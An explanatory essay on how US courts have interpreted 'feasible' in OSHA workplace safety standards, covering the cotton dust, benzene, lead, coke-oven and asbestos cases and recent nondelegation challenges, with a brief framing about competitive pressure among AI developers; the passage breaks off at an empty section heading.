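# Industry-wide economic feasibility in US workplace safety standards, and competitive pressure among AI developers

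## What the US workplace safety statute requires of a standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is the main federal law on workplace safety and health. It created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the Department of Labor that writes and enforces safety rules for private employers throughout the country. Until then the states had done most of this work. The Congressional Research Service reports in *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024) that a Senate committee cited testimony that there were 20% more disabling injuries at work in 1970 than in 1958, and that more Americans had died at work over four years than in the Vietnam War.

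Employers often challenge OSHA's rules in court, and one of their arguments is that they cannot afford to comply. Some AI developers now make a related argument, that competition prevents them from adopting safeguards. American judges have spent half a century working out how much weight to give the employers' argument, starting from only a few words in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970.

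### How OSHA makes a standard

The Secretary of Labor, acting through OSHA, issues and enforces the standards. A separate three-member board, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, decides disputes over enforcement. For the first two years after the Act took effect, the Secretary could adopt existing federal and private standards without a hearing. OSHA used this power in 1971 to adopt about 425 exposure limits, most of them from older rules for government contractors. The Secretary can also issue an emergency standard with immediate effect where workers face grave danger, though OSHA had done so only eleven times by December 2024. Any other new standard must follow the procedure in section 6(b).

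OSHA's text of section 6, *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, sets out the steps for issuing a standard. The Secretary publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allows thirty days for written data and comments. During that time, anyone with an interest may object and request a public hearing, which the Secretary must then announce. Within sixty days of the close of comments or of the hearing, the Secretary must issue a rule or decide against one, and publish the reasons. The courts have not held OSHA to these deadlines. Between 1981 and 2010, a standard took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took nineteen, according to a government count reported by the Congressional Research Service.

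Anyone whom the new standard may harm then has sixty days to petition a federal court of appeals to review it, so a company can challenge the standard without waiting for OSHA to cite the company for a violation. The petition does not suspend the standard unless the court orders it. These challenges usually come before most employers have tried to meet the standard, so the judges have to review a forecast of whether employers can meet it and pay for it.

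The cotton dust standard illustrates the whole process, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in detail in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", which in its worst form had disabled an estimated 35,000 working and retired mill hands, about one in twelve. In 1974 the government's research institute for occupational health recommended a limit below 200 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of fine dust per cubic metre of air, and a textile union asked for 100. OSHA proposed 200 for the whole industry in December 1976. It took comments for ninety days, held hearings in three cities and compiled a record of about 105,000 pages. The final standard, issued in June 1978, set limits of 200 micrograms for yarn making, 750 for weaving and a related process called slashing, and 500 for the rest of the industry. OSHA rejected the manufacturers'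 proposal of 500 for yarn making because it would have left a quarter of the workers there with some degree of the disease, and rejected the union's 100 because it judged that the industry's technology could not achieve it. The manufacturers challenged the standard in court, and the Supreme Court ruled three years after it was issued.

### Exposure limits and the order of controls

The figures in the cotton dust standard are permissible exposure limits (PELs). A PEL is the highest average concentration of a substance that a standard allows in workplace air, usually over an eight-hour day. Employers have considerable choice in how to reach the limit, but OSHA ranks the possible methods.

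Engineering controls come first. These are changes to the plant, such as enclosure and ventilation, that remove a hazard at its source. OSHA ranks work practices alongside them, such as keeping lids on containers or vacuuming dust instead of sweeping it. Respirators, the filtering masks that workers wear, come last, for emergencies and for jobs where the other methods are unavailable or inadequate. In the cotton mills, respirators were to protect workers during the four years that employers had to install engineering controls. Respirators rank last because a mask protects only its wearer, while ventilation cleans the air for everyone in the room without anyone having to remember to do anything. OSHA has also acknowledged that masks make work less comfortable and communication harder.

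This preference affects how strict a limit can be. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, examined four of the agency's health standards and found that OSHA disregards respirators when it determines the lowest limit industry can reach. For hexavalent chromium, a cancer-causing form of the metal that welders and platers inhale, OSHA first proposed a PEL of 1 microgram per cubic metre but settled on 5 because it judged that too many workplaces could not reach 1 through engineering and work practices. At 5 micrograms, 3.5% of exposed workers would need respirators, compared with 9.5% at 1 microgram. By OSHA's own estimate, the limit it chose would still allow between 10 and 45 additional lung cancer deaths for every thousand workers exposed over a 45-year career. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* finds this hard to square with the Act, since OSHA clearly considers respirators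 usable enough to require them elsewhere. Either the exclusion is unlawful or the agency has more freedom to decide what counts as feasible than people generally suppose. The second seems likelier, given the drawbacks of masks, but it means that what looks like a finding about technology is partly a policy choice.

### Significant risk

Before OSHA considers whether an industry can comply with a standard, it has to show that there is a hazard to fix. Section 3(8) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe or healthful employment. The phrase is loose enough that a company recently argued that Congress had given OSHA legislative power without guidance. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

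The Supreme Court had already given the phrase some content in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the benzene decision. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, a solvent and fuel component that can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that the limit should be as low as industry could manage because nobody had established a safe level for a carcinogen. Justice Stevens, writing for the largest group of justices in the majority, held that the Secretary must first find a significant risk that a change in practice can reduce, and must show that the risk more likely than not exists. He wrote that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. In his examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour might well be.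 The requirement can stop OSHA from tightening a limit at all. In 1985, according to a Department of Justice court filing, the Secretary found too little evidence of significant risk in cottonseed mills, even though medical experts agreed that the dust there had some of the same biological activity as textile-mill dust.

### Two kinds of feasibility

Once OSHA has found that a toxic substance poses a significant risk, section 6(b)(5) requires the Secretary to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. In the cotton dust case, the Supreme Court read "feasible" to mean capable of being done, so OSHA does not have to show that the benefits are worth the costs. But it must show that employers can physically achieve the limit and that the cost is bearable.

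A standard is technologically feasible if a typical firm can probably meet it in most of its operations with technology that exists or can be developed in time. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) gave the fullest early account of this test in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a challenge to OSHA's standard for airborne lead. The court held that OSHA may demand what only the most advanced plants have achieved, even if only in some operations and some of the time. OSHA may also set a limit that no plant has reached, provided the evidence shows that companies working vigorously and in good faith can develop the means before the deadline. Lawyers call such a statute "technology-forcing". The same court applied a similarly forgiving test in *North America's Building Trade Unions v. OSHA* (2017), when it rejected all five of industry's objections to a new limit for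 silica, the mineral dust that comes off sand and quartz. *D.C. Circuit Rejects Industry Challenges to Silica Rule and Remands to OSHA*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the court found it sufficient for OSHA to have shown a "reasonable possibility" that the typical employer could comply in most operations.

"Most operations" allows for exceptions. Where one process in an industry cannot meet the PEL, OSHA sometimes sets a higher limit for the air around that process and requires respirators to make up the difference, rather than raising the limit for the whole industry. For example, painters of large aircraft parts may work in air with up to 25 micrograms of hexavalent chromium per cubic metre, as long as their respirators reduce what they breathe to 5.

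In practice, OSHA has been much less bold than the lead decision allows. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, the agency looks for controls that are commonly known, readily available and already in some use in the industries concerned. It learns about them from site visits and surveys, which can show only what firms already do. For 1,3-butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, unions asked for a limit of 0.2 parts per million, and the government's research institute asked for a far lower one. OSHA chose 1 part per million, called the remaining risk "clearly significant", and did not explain why it could not go lower.

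A standard is economically feasible if the industry can bear its costs and survive with its competitive structure intact, meaning the number and relative strength of its firms. This finding is separate from technological feasibility. OSHA doubted that engineering controls would work in cotton weaving "even with massive expenditures by the industry", so cost was not the obstacle there. With a well-understood ventilation system, cost may be the only obstacle. According to the Harvard note, technology, not cost, set the final limit in each of OSHA's recent major health standards. That is some evidence that the economic test seldom determines how strict a standard can be, but the note surveyed only four standards, all of which OSHA finished. The survey therefore leaves out any stricter proposals that the agency dropped early because it expected a fight over cost.

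### What OSHA has to prove

Section 6(f) makes the Secretary's findings conclusive if "substantial evidence in the record considered as a whole" supports them. The Supreme Court defines substantial evidence as what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. Judges must consider contrary evidence, but OSHA does not lose merely because the same record could support the opposite conclusion. The test is still stricter than the one for most federal agencies, whose rules courts generally uphold unless they are "arbitrary and capricious". In 1992, for example, another federal appeals court reviewed a single OSHA rule containing more than 400 exposure limits. The court held that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule but had to prove significant risk for each of them, and that it had failed to do so.

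Courts review OSHA's predictions about technology less strictly. In the case on the lead standard, the D.C. Circuit required OSHA to show that engineers had at least conceived of methods likely to achieve the limit, and that the industries concerned could generally adopt them. OSHA did not have to identify the one device that would work, and it could rely on data from existing plants or on expert testimony. It also had to give a reasonable assessment of the likely range of costs and their effect on the industry. The judges thought it unreasonable to demand exact figures when nobody yet knew which equipment firms would buy. They admitted that this approach was somewhat circular, since the surest way to learn whether a new control works is to make an industry install it.

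The evidence must also address the right question, and the Act barely defines that question. The lead rulemaking drew comments and testimony from 150 parties and produced thousands of pages on feasibility, but the judges observed that Congress had said nothing about the word's meaning beyond section 6(b)(5) itself. The statute mentions only what is feasible, and it was courts that included the industry in the definition of economic feasibility. A limit that a prosperous mill with new machinery already meets may bankrupt an older mill, so before anyone can say whether a standard is affordable, someone has to decide whether it must be affordable for each firm that has to comply or for the industry as a whole.

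## Why "feasible" means achievable and not worth the cost

The textile manufacturers who challenged the cotton dust standard argued that they could not afford it and that OSHA had never shown the protection to be worth the cost. The second argument, if accepted, would have required OSHA to justify every exposure limit by weighing costs against benefits. An industry that could afford to comply could then still defeat a limit by showing that it improved health too little for the money. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the second argument and three dissented.

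The manufacturers wanted OSHA to show that the health improvement from its stricter dust limit was significant in light of the cost, and the evidence gave their argument some support. Byssinosis often starts as tightness in the chest on Mondays, after a weekend away from the dust, and can end in irreversible lung damage. OSHA relied on a study in which the share of workers with the disease rose steadily with the amount of dust. In yarn making, about 13% of workers would still have at least the mildest grade at OSHA's limit of 200 micrograms, compared with 25% at the industry's 500. The stricter limit would therefore roughly halve the number of cases, and some of the cases it prevented would be mild. The manufacturers said they were not asking anyone to put a dollar value on workers' lives, but the Secretary replied that any meaningful comparison would have to do so.

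It was uncertain how the Court would rule. In the benzene case a year earlier, only Justice Powell had expressly decided whether a standard's benefits had to justify its costs. He sided with industry, while four dissenters leaned the other way. Powell took no part in the cotton dust case. The justices heard it on 21 January 1981, the day after Ronald Reagan became president. The new Secretary of Labor then asked the Court to send the standard back to him for further consideration, and the Court refused.

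### The majority's argument

Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, began with the dictionary definition of "feasible", which is "capable of being done". Achievability is therefore the only limit on the protection that section 6(b)(5) requires. On this reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits in 1970 and had put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. OSHA would be overriding Congress if it struck a different balance.

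Brennan then compared the Act with statutes that require weighing costs against benefits. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal projects if their benefits exceeded their estimated costs. A 1978 law on offshore drilling is better evidence because it contains both tests. It required drillers to use the safest technologies that were "economically feasible", and made a separate exception where the added benefits were clearly too small to justify the added costs. The exception would have been redundant if "economically feasible" already required that comparison. The drilling law shows that Congress could tell the two tests apart, though it is weak evidence of what legislators had in mind in 1970, because it came eight years after the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

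The manufacturers also argued that section 3(8) required cost-benefit analysis, because it says every standard must be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" and a requirement that costs far more than it achieves is hardly reasonable. Brennan did not deny that the phrase might call for balancing when it stands alone, but he said a general definition could not override the specific instruction Congress had added for toxic substances. In his example, cost-benefit analysis supports a limit of 1,000 micrograms and feasibility analysis supports 500. If OSHA had to satisfy both tests, it would always end up at 1,000, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect.

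Section 3(8) still limited what OSHA could require. OSHA had to find a significant risk, as the benzene decision required. Brennan also suggested that if one respirator protected a worker as well as five, section 3(8) might prevent OSHA from insisting on five, even if employers could afford them. So OSHA may have to choose the cheaper of two equally protective measures, but it does not have to accept less protection to save money.

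Brennan turned last to the legislative history, which he conceded was not "crystal clear". An early House bill would have required standards under which no employee suffered any impairment of health. Senator Javits added the idea of feasibility because he feared that such language required absolute safety. Senator Dominick still worried that the bill could "close every business in this nation", and tried to delete the whole sentence. When that failed, he helped write a compromise that confined the provision to toxic materials and harmful physical agents, protected workers only against "material" impairment, and kept the feasibility limit. Both senators objected to requiring the impossible, and neither proposed that OSHA compare costs with benefits.

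Congress knew that the Act would be expensive. Senator Yarborough told his colleagues that the costs would raise the price of consumer goods and were worth paying. The Senate committee reported that careless employers were undercutting careful ones, and that many firms, especially small ones, could not invest in safety and "survive competitively, unless all are compelled to do so". Congress treated this competitive pressure as a reason for a binding national standard. An employer that cannot afford a ventilation system while its rivals go without may be able to afford one when they all have to buy it.

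The manufacturers made one practical argument that the history does not answer. They said that money for safety is limited, and that an agency that never compares costs with benefits may make an industry spend heavily on one hazard while a worse one goes unaddressed. Brennan replied that this was an argument about which hazards OSHA should regulate first. Other parts of the Act might let OSHA consider costs and benefits in that choice, but he expressed no view on whether they did. His reply is sound as far as the statute goes. It also means that once OSHA has chosen to regulate a toxic substance, the fact that the money could do more good elsewhere is no reason to set a limit looser than the feasible one.

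The Court held only that the Act does not require cost-benefit analysis. Justice Rehnquist inferred that OSHA could still use it. That is hard to reconcile with Brennan's statement that a standard based on a different balance from the one Congress struck would be "inconsistent with the command" of section 6(b)(5). The more natural reading is that OSHA may calculate and publish costs and benefits but may not choose a weaker limit because of the result.

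### The dissents

Justice Stewart would have struck down the standard without reaching the question of cost-benefit analysis. He wrote that everyone agreed a standard must at least be economically feasible, and that nobody can judge feasibility without a fairly clear idea of the cost. OSHA had two estimates. One covered the limits it eventually adopted, but OSHA rejected that estimate as far too high. The other came from industry and assumed looser limits for most of the work. OSHA decided that this figure was too high even for the looser limits, so it used the figure as the cost of the stricter ones. Stewart called this "unsupported speculation".

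OSHA's reasoning was flawed, as Stewart said, because nothing showed that the two errors would cancel out. The majority admitted that an estimate for the actual standard would have been preferable, but it pointed out that the industry had withheld data OSHA needed and that the Act requires only the best available evidence. It also noted that OSHA's contractor had found the industry could survive a cost more than four times OSHA's estimate. This last point is the best answer to Stewart, because with that much margin, even a badly wrong estimate can support a finding of feasibility.

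Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger, objected to the statute rather than the evidence. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to an agency. In Rehnquist's view, Congress could have required, forbidden or permitted cost-benefit analysis, but it chose none of these. He thought it wrote "to the extent feasible" to hide the disagreement, and he had no doubt that a bill settling the matter would have failed. This left the Secretary to decide how many deaths to accept to save how much money, a decision Rehnquist thought only elected legislators could make. He would have upheld the early version of the bill, which required protecting everyone regardless of cost, because that command was clear, even if unrealistic.

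Rehnquist also used the drilling law against the majority. If Congress writes "economically feasible" when that is what it means, he argued, there is no reason to limit "feasible" on its own to technology and economics. It might as well cover what is administratively or politically feasible. Brennan answered in a footnote that a statute is not unconstitutional merely because people have argued for more than one reading of it. Rehnquist replied that he was objecting to Congress's failure to choose among the readings.

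The majority had the stronger argument about cost-benefit analysis, since nothing in the statute's text or the debates indicates that OSHA should weigh costs against benefits. Rehnquist's charge has more force about how much economic damage makes a standard infeasible. Even if "feasible" means "capable of being done", someone has to set that limit, and the statute gives no guidance.

### Why safety standards are different

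Brennan's reading covers only "toxic materials or harmful physical agents". Much of OSHA's work concerns ordinary accidents, for which the law developed differently, through a dispute over the lockout/tagout rule. When workers service a machine, someone may switch it on and crush them. Lockout means putting a lock on the circuit breaker or other switch, and tagout means hanging a warning tag on it. In 1989 OSHA required lockout across almost all industries, but allowed tagout in some cases, and estimated that the rule could prevent 122 deaths a year.

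The United Auto Workers and the National Association of Manufacturers both sued. The union argued that a moving machine is a "harmful physical agent", so OSHA had to adopt the strictest feasible rule. The manufacturers argued that section 6(b)(5) did not apply and that, without it, the Act gave OSHA no guidance. Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *International Union, UAW v. OSHA*, Judge Stephen Williams (1991) agreed with OSHA that section 6(b)(5) covers hazards that harm people slowly or invisibly, such as carcinogens and loud noise. Elsewhere the Act uses "harmful physical agents" alongside words like "exposure" and "concentrations", which fit a chemical but not a saw blade. And if the phrase covered every hazard, the amendment that confined the provision to toxic materials and physical agents would be pointless.

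That left only "reasonably necessary or appropriate". OSHA claimed that for safety hazards, feasibility limited how strict a standard could be but set no minimum. Once it had found a significant risk, it could do nothing, push an industry to the edge of ruin, or choose any point in between. Williams thought this was too much power. Costs differ from firm to firm, he wrote, so "the power to vary the stringency" of a standard is the power to decide which firms survive. The court sent the rule back to OSHA for a narrower reading of the Act. It suggested that cost-benefit analysis would be one acceptable reading, since courts have long understood a "reasonable" precaution to be one whose burden is justified by the harm it prevents.

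In *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1993), OSHA declined the suggestion to use formal cost-benefit analysis and listed six limits on its own discretion. Among other things, a safety standard must substantially reduce a significant risk, be feasible, and use the most cost-effective measures. These would not have been enough for Williams (1994), in *International Union, UAW v. OSHA*, because none of them sets how much safety OSHA must provide. The court upheld the rule because OSHA now also read the Act as requiring "a high degree of worker protection" wherever it found a significant safety risk. Under that reading, OSHA could depart only modestly from the strictness that section 6(b)(5) demands for toxic substances.

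The court did not decide whether the costs of a safety standard must be reasonably related to its benefits. OSHA had found that they were for lockout/tagout, and the manufacturers did not dispute the finding. But Williams noticed that OSHA's criteria do not guarantee such a relation. In an industry with very few workers at risk and customers who will pay almost any price, a rule could cost billions, save hardly anyone and still count as feasible. The problem is greater for toxic substances, where the cotton dust decision rules out the comparison of costs and benefits that would identify such a rule.

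### Challenges in the 2020s

The 1991 ruling relied on *Chevron* deference, the principle that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that principle in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The cotton dust decision came three years before *Chevron* and does not depend on it. Brennan interpreted "feasible" from the statute's text, structure and history, much as judges are now expected to do under *Loper Bright*. His reading is therefore about as secure as before. The deference that courts give to OSHA's factual findings about costs and technology is also about as secure, because it comes from section 6(f) of the Act.

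OSHA's position on safety standards is easier to challenge. *Loper Bright* did not overturn earlier rulings that had relied on *Chevron*, so the lockout/tagout rule is probably safe. But a company challenging a new safety standard could argue that the best reading of "reasonably necessary or appropriate" requires cost-benefit analysis, and OSHA could no longer win just by showing that its own reading was reasonable. It would have to rely on another passage of *Loper Bright*, which says that Congress sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" to give an agency discretion. Claiming more discretion would, however, make OSHA more vulnerable to Rehnquist's objection.

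A contractor called Allstates had already revived that objection. OSHA had fined the company $10,000 over an injury on a catwalk, and the company asked for a nationwide order against the agency's power to set safety standards. By then the 1994 solution looked doubtful. The D.C. Circuit had allowed OSHA to save a vague statute by promising restraint. But as the law professor Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Is OSHA Unconstitutional?*, in 2001 the Supreme Court squarely rejected the idea that an agency's own policy judgments can cure a delegation problem, so the limits had to come from Congress.

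A delegation is valid if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, and the Supreme Court has found a violation of the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2023), two of the three Sixth Circuit judges found such a principle in the Occupational Safety and Health Act. They relied on the Act's stated purposes, its restriction to the workplace, and the limits of significant risk and feasibility that the Supreme Court had already read into section 3(8). In a footnote they noted that the Court's 2001 decision had listed section 6(b)(5), the feasibility provision, among the delegations it had upheld. Rehnquist's argument about "feasible" has thus had less success than the parallel argument about "reasonably necessary or appropriate", the phrase Allstates challenged.

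The Supreme Court declined to hear *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* in July 2024, four days after *Loper Bright*. Justice Clarence Thomas (2024) dissented, and Justice Gorsuch would also have taken the case. Thomas wrote that the Act may be the broadest delegation in federal law, and compared it to letting the tax authority impose any tax it deems "appropriate". He counted at least five justices who had shown interest in rethinking the doctrine. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about fees that subsidise telephone and internet service, the Court again applied the intelligible-principle test and upheld the statute. Two of Thomas's five, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, were in the majority. That makes a successful challenge to OSHA's powers less likely than it seemed in 2024, though telephone fees are a much narrower subject than the safety of nearly every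 workplace in the country.

### What the Court left undecided

These disputes don't settle how heavy a cost an industry must bear, which the cotton dust majority addressed in footnote 55. The manufacturers had asked whether OSHA could establish economic feasibility merely by concluding that a standard would not put the industry out of business. But in their written arguments they mostly attacked the evidence, which let Brennan say as little as possible about the question.

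OSHA had found that the cost was "well within the financial capability" of the industries concerned and that those industries could still meet demand for cotton products. Brennan took this to mean that the industry would "maintain long-term profitability and competitiveness", and held that calling such a standard feasible fits the plain meaning of the word. He wrote that the Court was not deciding whether a standard that did threaten long-term profitability and competitiveness could also be feasible.

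So the Court decided that long-term profitability and competitiveness are enough for economic feasibility, but left open whether they are necessary. If "feasible" means only "capable of being done", a standard that permanently reduced an industry's profits but left it running might still qualify. In the footnote, the Court also cites the decision on the lead standard, in which the D.C. Circuit asked whether a standard threatens "the competitive stability of an industry", but the Court does not adopt that phrase as the outer limit. Williams was similarly careful in 1991, writing that the Supreme Court "appeared to regard" a standard as feasible if it posed no such threat, and that OSHA and the courts had since elaborated the idea.

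The justices were just as brief about individual firms. OSHA had predicted that some marginal firms might shut down rather than comply, and the majority quoted the prediction without objecting to it. But it was reviewing the case only for gross error by the court below, and it did not itself explain why a standard that closes some mills can still be feasible. For that explanation, it cited an earlier D.C. Circuit decision on asbestos, *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), in footnote 55.

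## Why the test looks at the industry and not the firm

Trade unions brought the asbestos case. In 1972 OSHA limited workplace air to two asbestos fibres per millilitre, but it gave employers until July 1976 to comply and allowed five in the meantime. The government's research institute for occupational health had recommended a two-year wait. The unions objected to the extra time and argued that OSHA should not have considered employers' costs at all.

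Judge McGowan, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), thought that a ruinously expensive standard is not "feasible" in the ordinary sense of the word. He doubted that Congress had meant to protect employees by putting their employers out of business. But he did not want "recalcitrant employers or industries" to use cost to avoid the Act. He wrote that a standard can be feasible even if it burdens employers financially and cuts their profits. It can also be feasible even if it bankrupts an employer who has fallen behind the rest of the industry on safety and cannot afford to catch up.

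The problem becomes more serious as a standard threatens more firms. If only a few leading firms could comply quickly, OSHA might have to allow more time to keep those firms from taking over the market. It could also consider whether the industry would lose customers to imports or substitute products, as industry witnesses had predicted. McGowan called these examples tentative. No employer had asked the court to strike the standard down, so the court did not have to decide exactly where the limit lay.

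### From asbestos to lead

A year later the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, adopted the same reading in another case that unions had brought, this one about power presses, which stamp metal parts. By one estimate, one in five press operators would suffer a debilitating injury over thirty years, often the loss of a hand or part of one. In 1971 OSHA had adopted a private standards body's rule that operators should never have to put their hands in the press, even to feed it. OSHA revoked the rule in 1974, partly because it found the cost prohibitive, and there was evidence that the rule would close many small stamping shops. The unions replied that Congress had intended to close such businesses.

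In *American Federation of Labor & Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Brennan*, Judge Gibbons (1975) rejected that argument, remarking that the surest way to eliminate industrial hazards is to eliminate industry. He accepted that Congress had expected some firms to close. But while McGowan had described a failing employer that neglected safety, Gibbons described one "so marginally efficient or productive" that it could not meet a standard every other firm could meet, which may be nobody's fault.

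Gibbons also explained why OSHA cannot ignore the ruin of a whole industry. He wrote that employers who would go bankrupt by complying will evade the rule instead, and that OSHA could not enforce a rule that most of an industry ignored. Inspectors can deal with one defiant firm but not with thousands. Taken alone, this argument would reward an industry that could afford to comply but refused. Gibbons avoided that result by limiting the argument to economically impossible standards.

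OSHA still had to reconsider its decision on the presses. It had shown that it could not apply the rule to every press, but it then dropped the rule for all of them, though the record suggested that many could meet it at a bearable cost. The court told OSHA to explain why it had not kept the rule for those presses, or kept it generally and granted exceptions. So showing that a rule is infeasible across an industry does not by itself justify abandoning it where it is feasible.

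Employers brought the next case, which involved much larger sums. Steelmakers bake coal into coke, a fuel for blast furnaces, and the ovens leak carcinogenic gas. People who had worked on top of the ovens for five years or more died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate. Estimates of the cost of OSHA's new limit ranged from $240 million to $1.28 billion a year. The companies pointed to a forecast that earnings per share would fall by about 13%. They also said that they already needed to find $39.3 billion of capital between 1976 and 1983, and that the extra cost could lead to more steel imports.

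In *American Iron and Steel Institute v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, Judge Rosenn (1978) upheld the limit for the Third Circuit. He wrote that Congress had not wanted to protect workers "at the price of crippling an industry or rendering it extinct", but he saw no sign that this standard would do either. The steel industry was profitable, and none of its spokesmen had testified that the standard would endanger the coke industry's existence. He also gave weight to the support of the steelworkers' union, whose members would suffer as much as anyone if OSHA was wrong.

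This reasoning is weak for the highest cost estimate, $1.28 billion a year. That was well above the roughly $857 million that twelve steel producers earned annually after tax, yet Rosenn accepted the Secretary's finding that the industry could afford it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because companies can deduct costs from their taxable income and raise their prices, and one study projected that steel prices would rise by only about half a percent. But Rosenn did not work through these points, and relied heavily on the industry's failure to claim that its survival was at stake.

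In its 1980 decision on lead, the D.C. Circuit combined these opinions into a formula that later courts have generally used. OSHA must "construct a reasonable estimate of compliance costs" and show a "reasonable likelihood" that the costs "will not threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry". The court took the part about existence from the coke-oven case and the part about competitive structure from the asbestos case. A standard can pass this test even if it would "portend disaster for some marginal firms". Because OSHA may set a limit that depends on unproven equipment, the court also added some protection against wasted money by requiring OSHA to show that the equipment would reduce exposure significantly even if it fell short of the limit.

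### Which harms count

When employers argue about cost, they often conflate heavy expense, the closure of some firms, greater market concentration and the end of the industry.

High costs alone do not make a standard infeasible. The steel companies' 13% fall in earnings would have counted against the standard only if it had led to something worse. In the case on OSHA's lead standard, the D.C. Circuit held that judges must compare even a frighteningly large total cost with the industry's profits and with the likely effect on consumer prices. Gibbons and Rosenn also both wrote about weighing costs against workers' health. Since the Supreme Court's cotton dust decision, OSHA cannot use that comparison to justify a weaker limit for a toxic substance, so the cost matters only for its effect on the industry.

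A standard can also be feasible even if it forces some firms to close. In the lead case, one consultant predicted that 15% of the plants that recycle scrap lead would close. This did not trouble the judges, because the consultant had also called many of these plants inefficient and expected the closures to take 35 years. But OSHA cannot lower its estimate of a standard's cost by leaving out what the closing firms would have had to spend to comply. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected that method as circular in its own cotton dust ruling.

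Greater concentration does count, but only beyond a point that none of these courts defined. The D.C. Circuit wrote of "undue concentration" and of rules that might "wreck" an industry's competitive stability, so a feasible standard may still close some firms and leave the industry somewhat more concentrated. Closing ten of a hundred small foundries may make little difference to customers, but closing ten of twelve suppliers would change the industry, even if the remaining two could meet all the demand. During the lead rulemaking, OSHA suggested that a standard might be feasible even if it threatened the industry's competitive structure by destroying a whole subgroup of firms. The judges did not rule on this idea because OSHA had not relied on it. The idea is hard to reconcile with their formula, under which a threat to competitive structure is a sufficient objection even if the industry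 survives.

A standard that would end an industry is almost always infeasible. Gibbons allowed one exception, in which OSHA could ban an activity that was extremely dangerous, had little social value, and could not be made safe with any available technology. Nobody had proposed such a ban for power presses, so his remark is only a hint of what a court might accept.

### Why a weak firm does not set the limit

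The Act tells OSHA to protect every employee, including those at struggling firms, who breathe the same dust as anyone else. If a standard had to be affordable for each firm, OSHA could set a single limit loose enough for the weakest. Suppose three firms can afford to reduce dust to 50, 100 and 200 micrograms. The limit for all three would be 200, and workers at the two stronger firms would lose protection that their employers could afford. OSHA could instead give each firm its own limit, but the firm that had spent least on ventilation might then get the loosest limit and keep the lowest costs. In both cases a firm could gain by neglecting safety, which is what McGowan wanted to prevent.

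This reasoning is most convincing when employers could have acted earlier, and less so when the problem is an old plant. The asbestos record showed that some plants, usually the newer ones, had much lower dust levels than others in the same industry. A firm may therefore be behind because of when it built its factory, and its closure would not be a fair penalty for neglect. A better justification is that the Act puts workers' health ahead of any particular employer's survival, whether or not the employer is to blame. This is harsher than McGowan's example of the laggard, but it fits the statute more closely, since section 6(b)(5) protects employees and does not mention employers' fault.

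Sometimes a whole industry has lagged. OSHA found that the primary lead smelters, which produce lead from ore, had relied on respirators and blood tests instead of basic controls such as vacuum sweeping and exhaust ventilation. OSHA could not treat all of them as marginal firms, because then no firms would be left in the industry. It gave them ten years to reach the final limit, and the D.C. Circuit called this period perhaps the most important reason for finding the standard feasible. Extra time lets an industry replace equipment gradually, but its past neglect does not permanently exempt it from the limit.

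### When every competitor has to pay

The Senate committee wanted a national standard to stop careless employers from undercutting careful ones. When every firm has to pay for ventilation, they can all raise their prices to cover it. Gibbons quoted the committee's report to support his view that some marginal firms might close. The committee thought careful employers were at the greatest disadvantage when a disease takes many years to appear. An employer who neglects such a hazard will seldom have to pay for the consequences, even through workers' compensation, so it has no financial reason to spend on prevention.

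The argument is strongest if the rule costs each firm about the same amount per unit of output, but the cost per unit often varies. Suppose a ventilation system costs $1 million a year regardless of the size of the plant. A mill that makes a million rolls of cloth a year has to recover $1 a roll, while a mill that makes 200,000 has to recover $5. If the large mills set the market price and raise it by $1, the small mill is $4 worse off on every roll, so the rule has put it at a new disadvantage.

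Some of this inequality is fair, because a firm that installed ventilation early has been paying for it while its rivals undercut it. The standard removes that handicap by making the rivals pay too. The small mill's $4 has no such justification, but the law allows it because a standard may put marginal firms out of business, though not if it endangers so many small mills that the large ones would control the market. OSHA therefore has to consider whether the industry would stay competitive, as well as whether it would survive. If a standard cost every competitor the same, it would be much less likely to change which of them survive.

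The argument also assumes that the rule binds every competitor. OSHA has no authority over foreign factories, so American firms can lose business to them even if every domestic rival complies. Makers of substitute products may also avoid the cost. McGowan mentioned both possibilities, and the steel companies raised the threat of imports in the coke-oven case. The predicted price rise of half a percent suggests that the standard alone would not have driven many customers abroad, but Rosenn did not estimate the number.

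### Deadlines and competing segments

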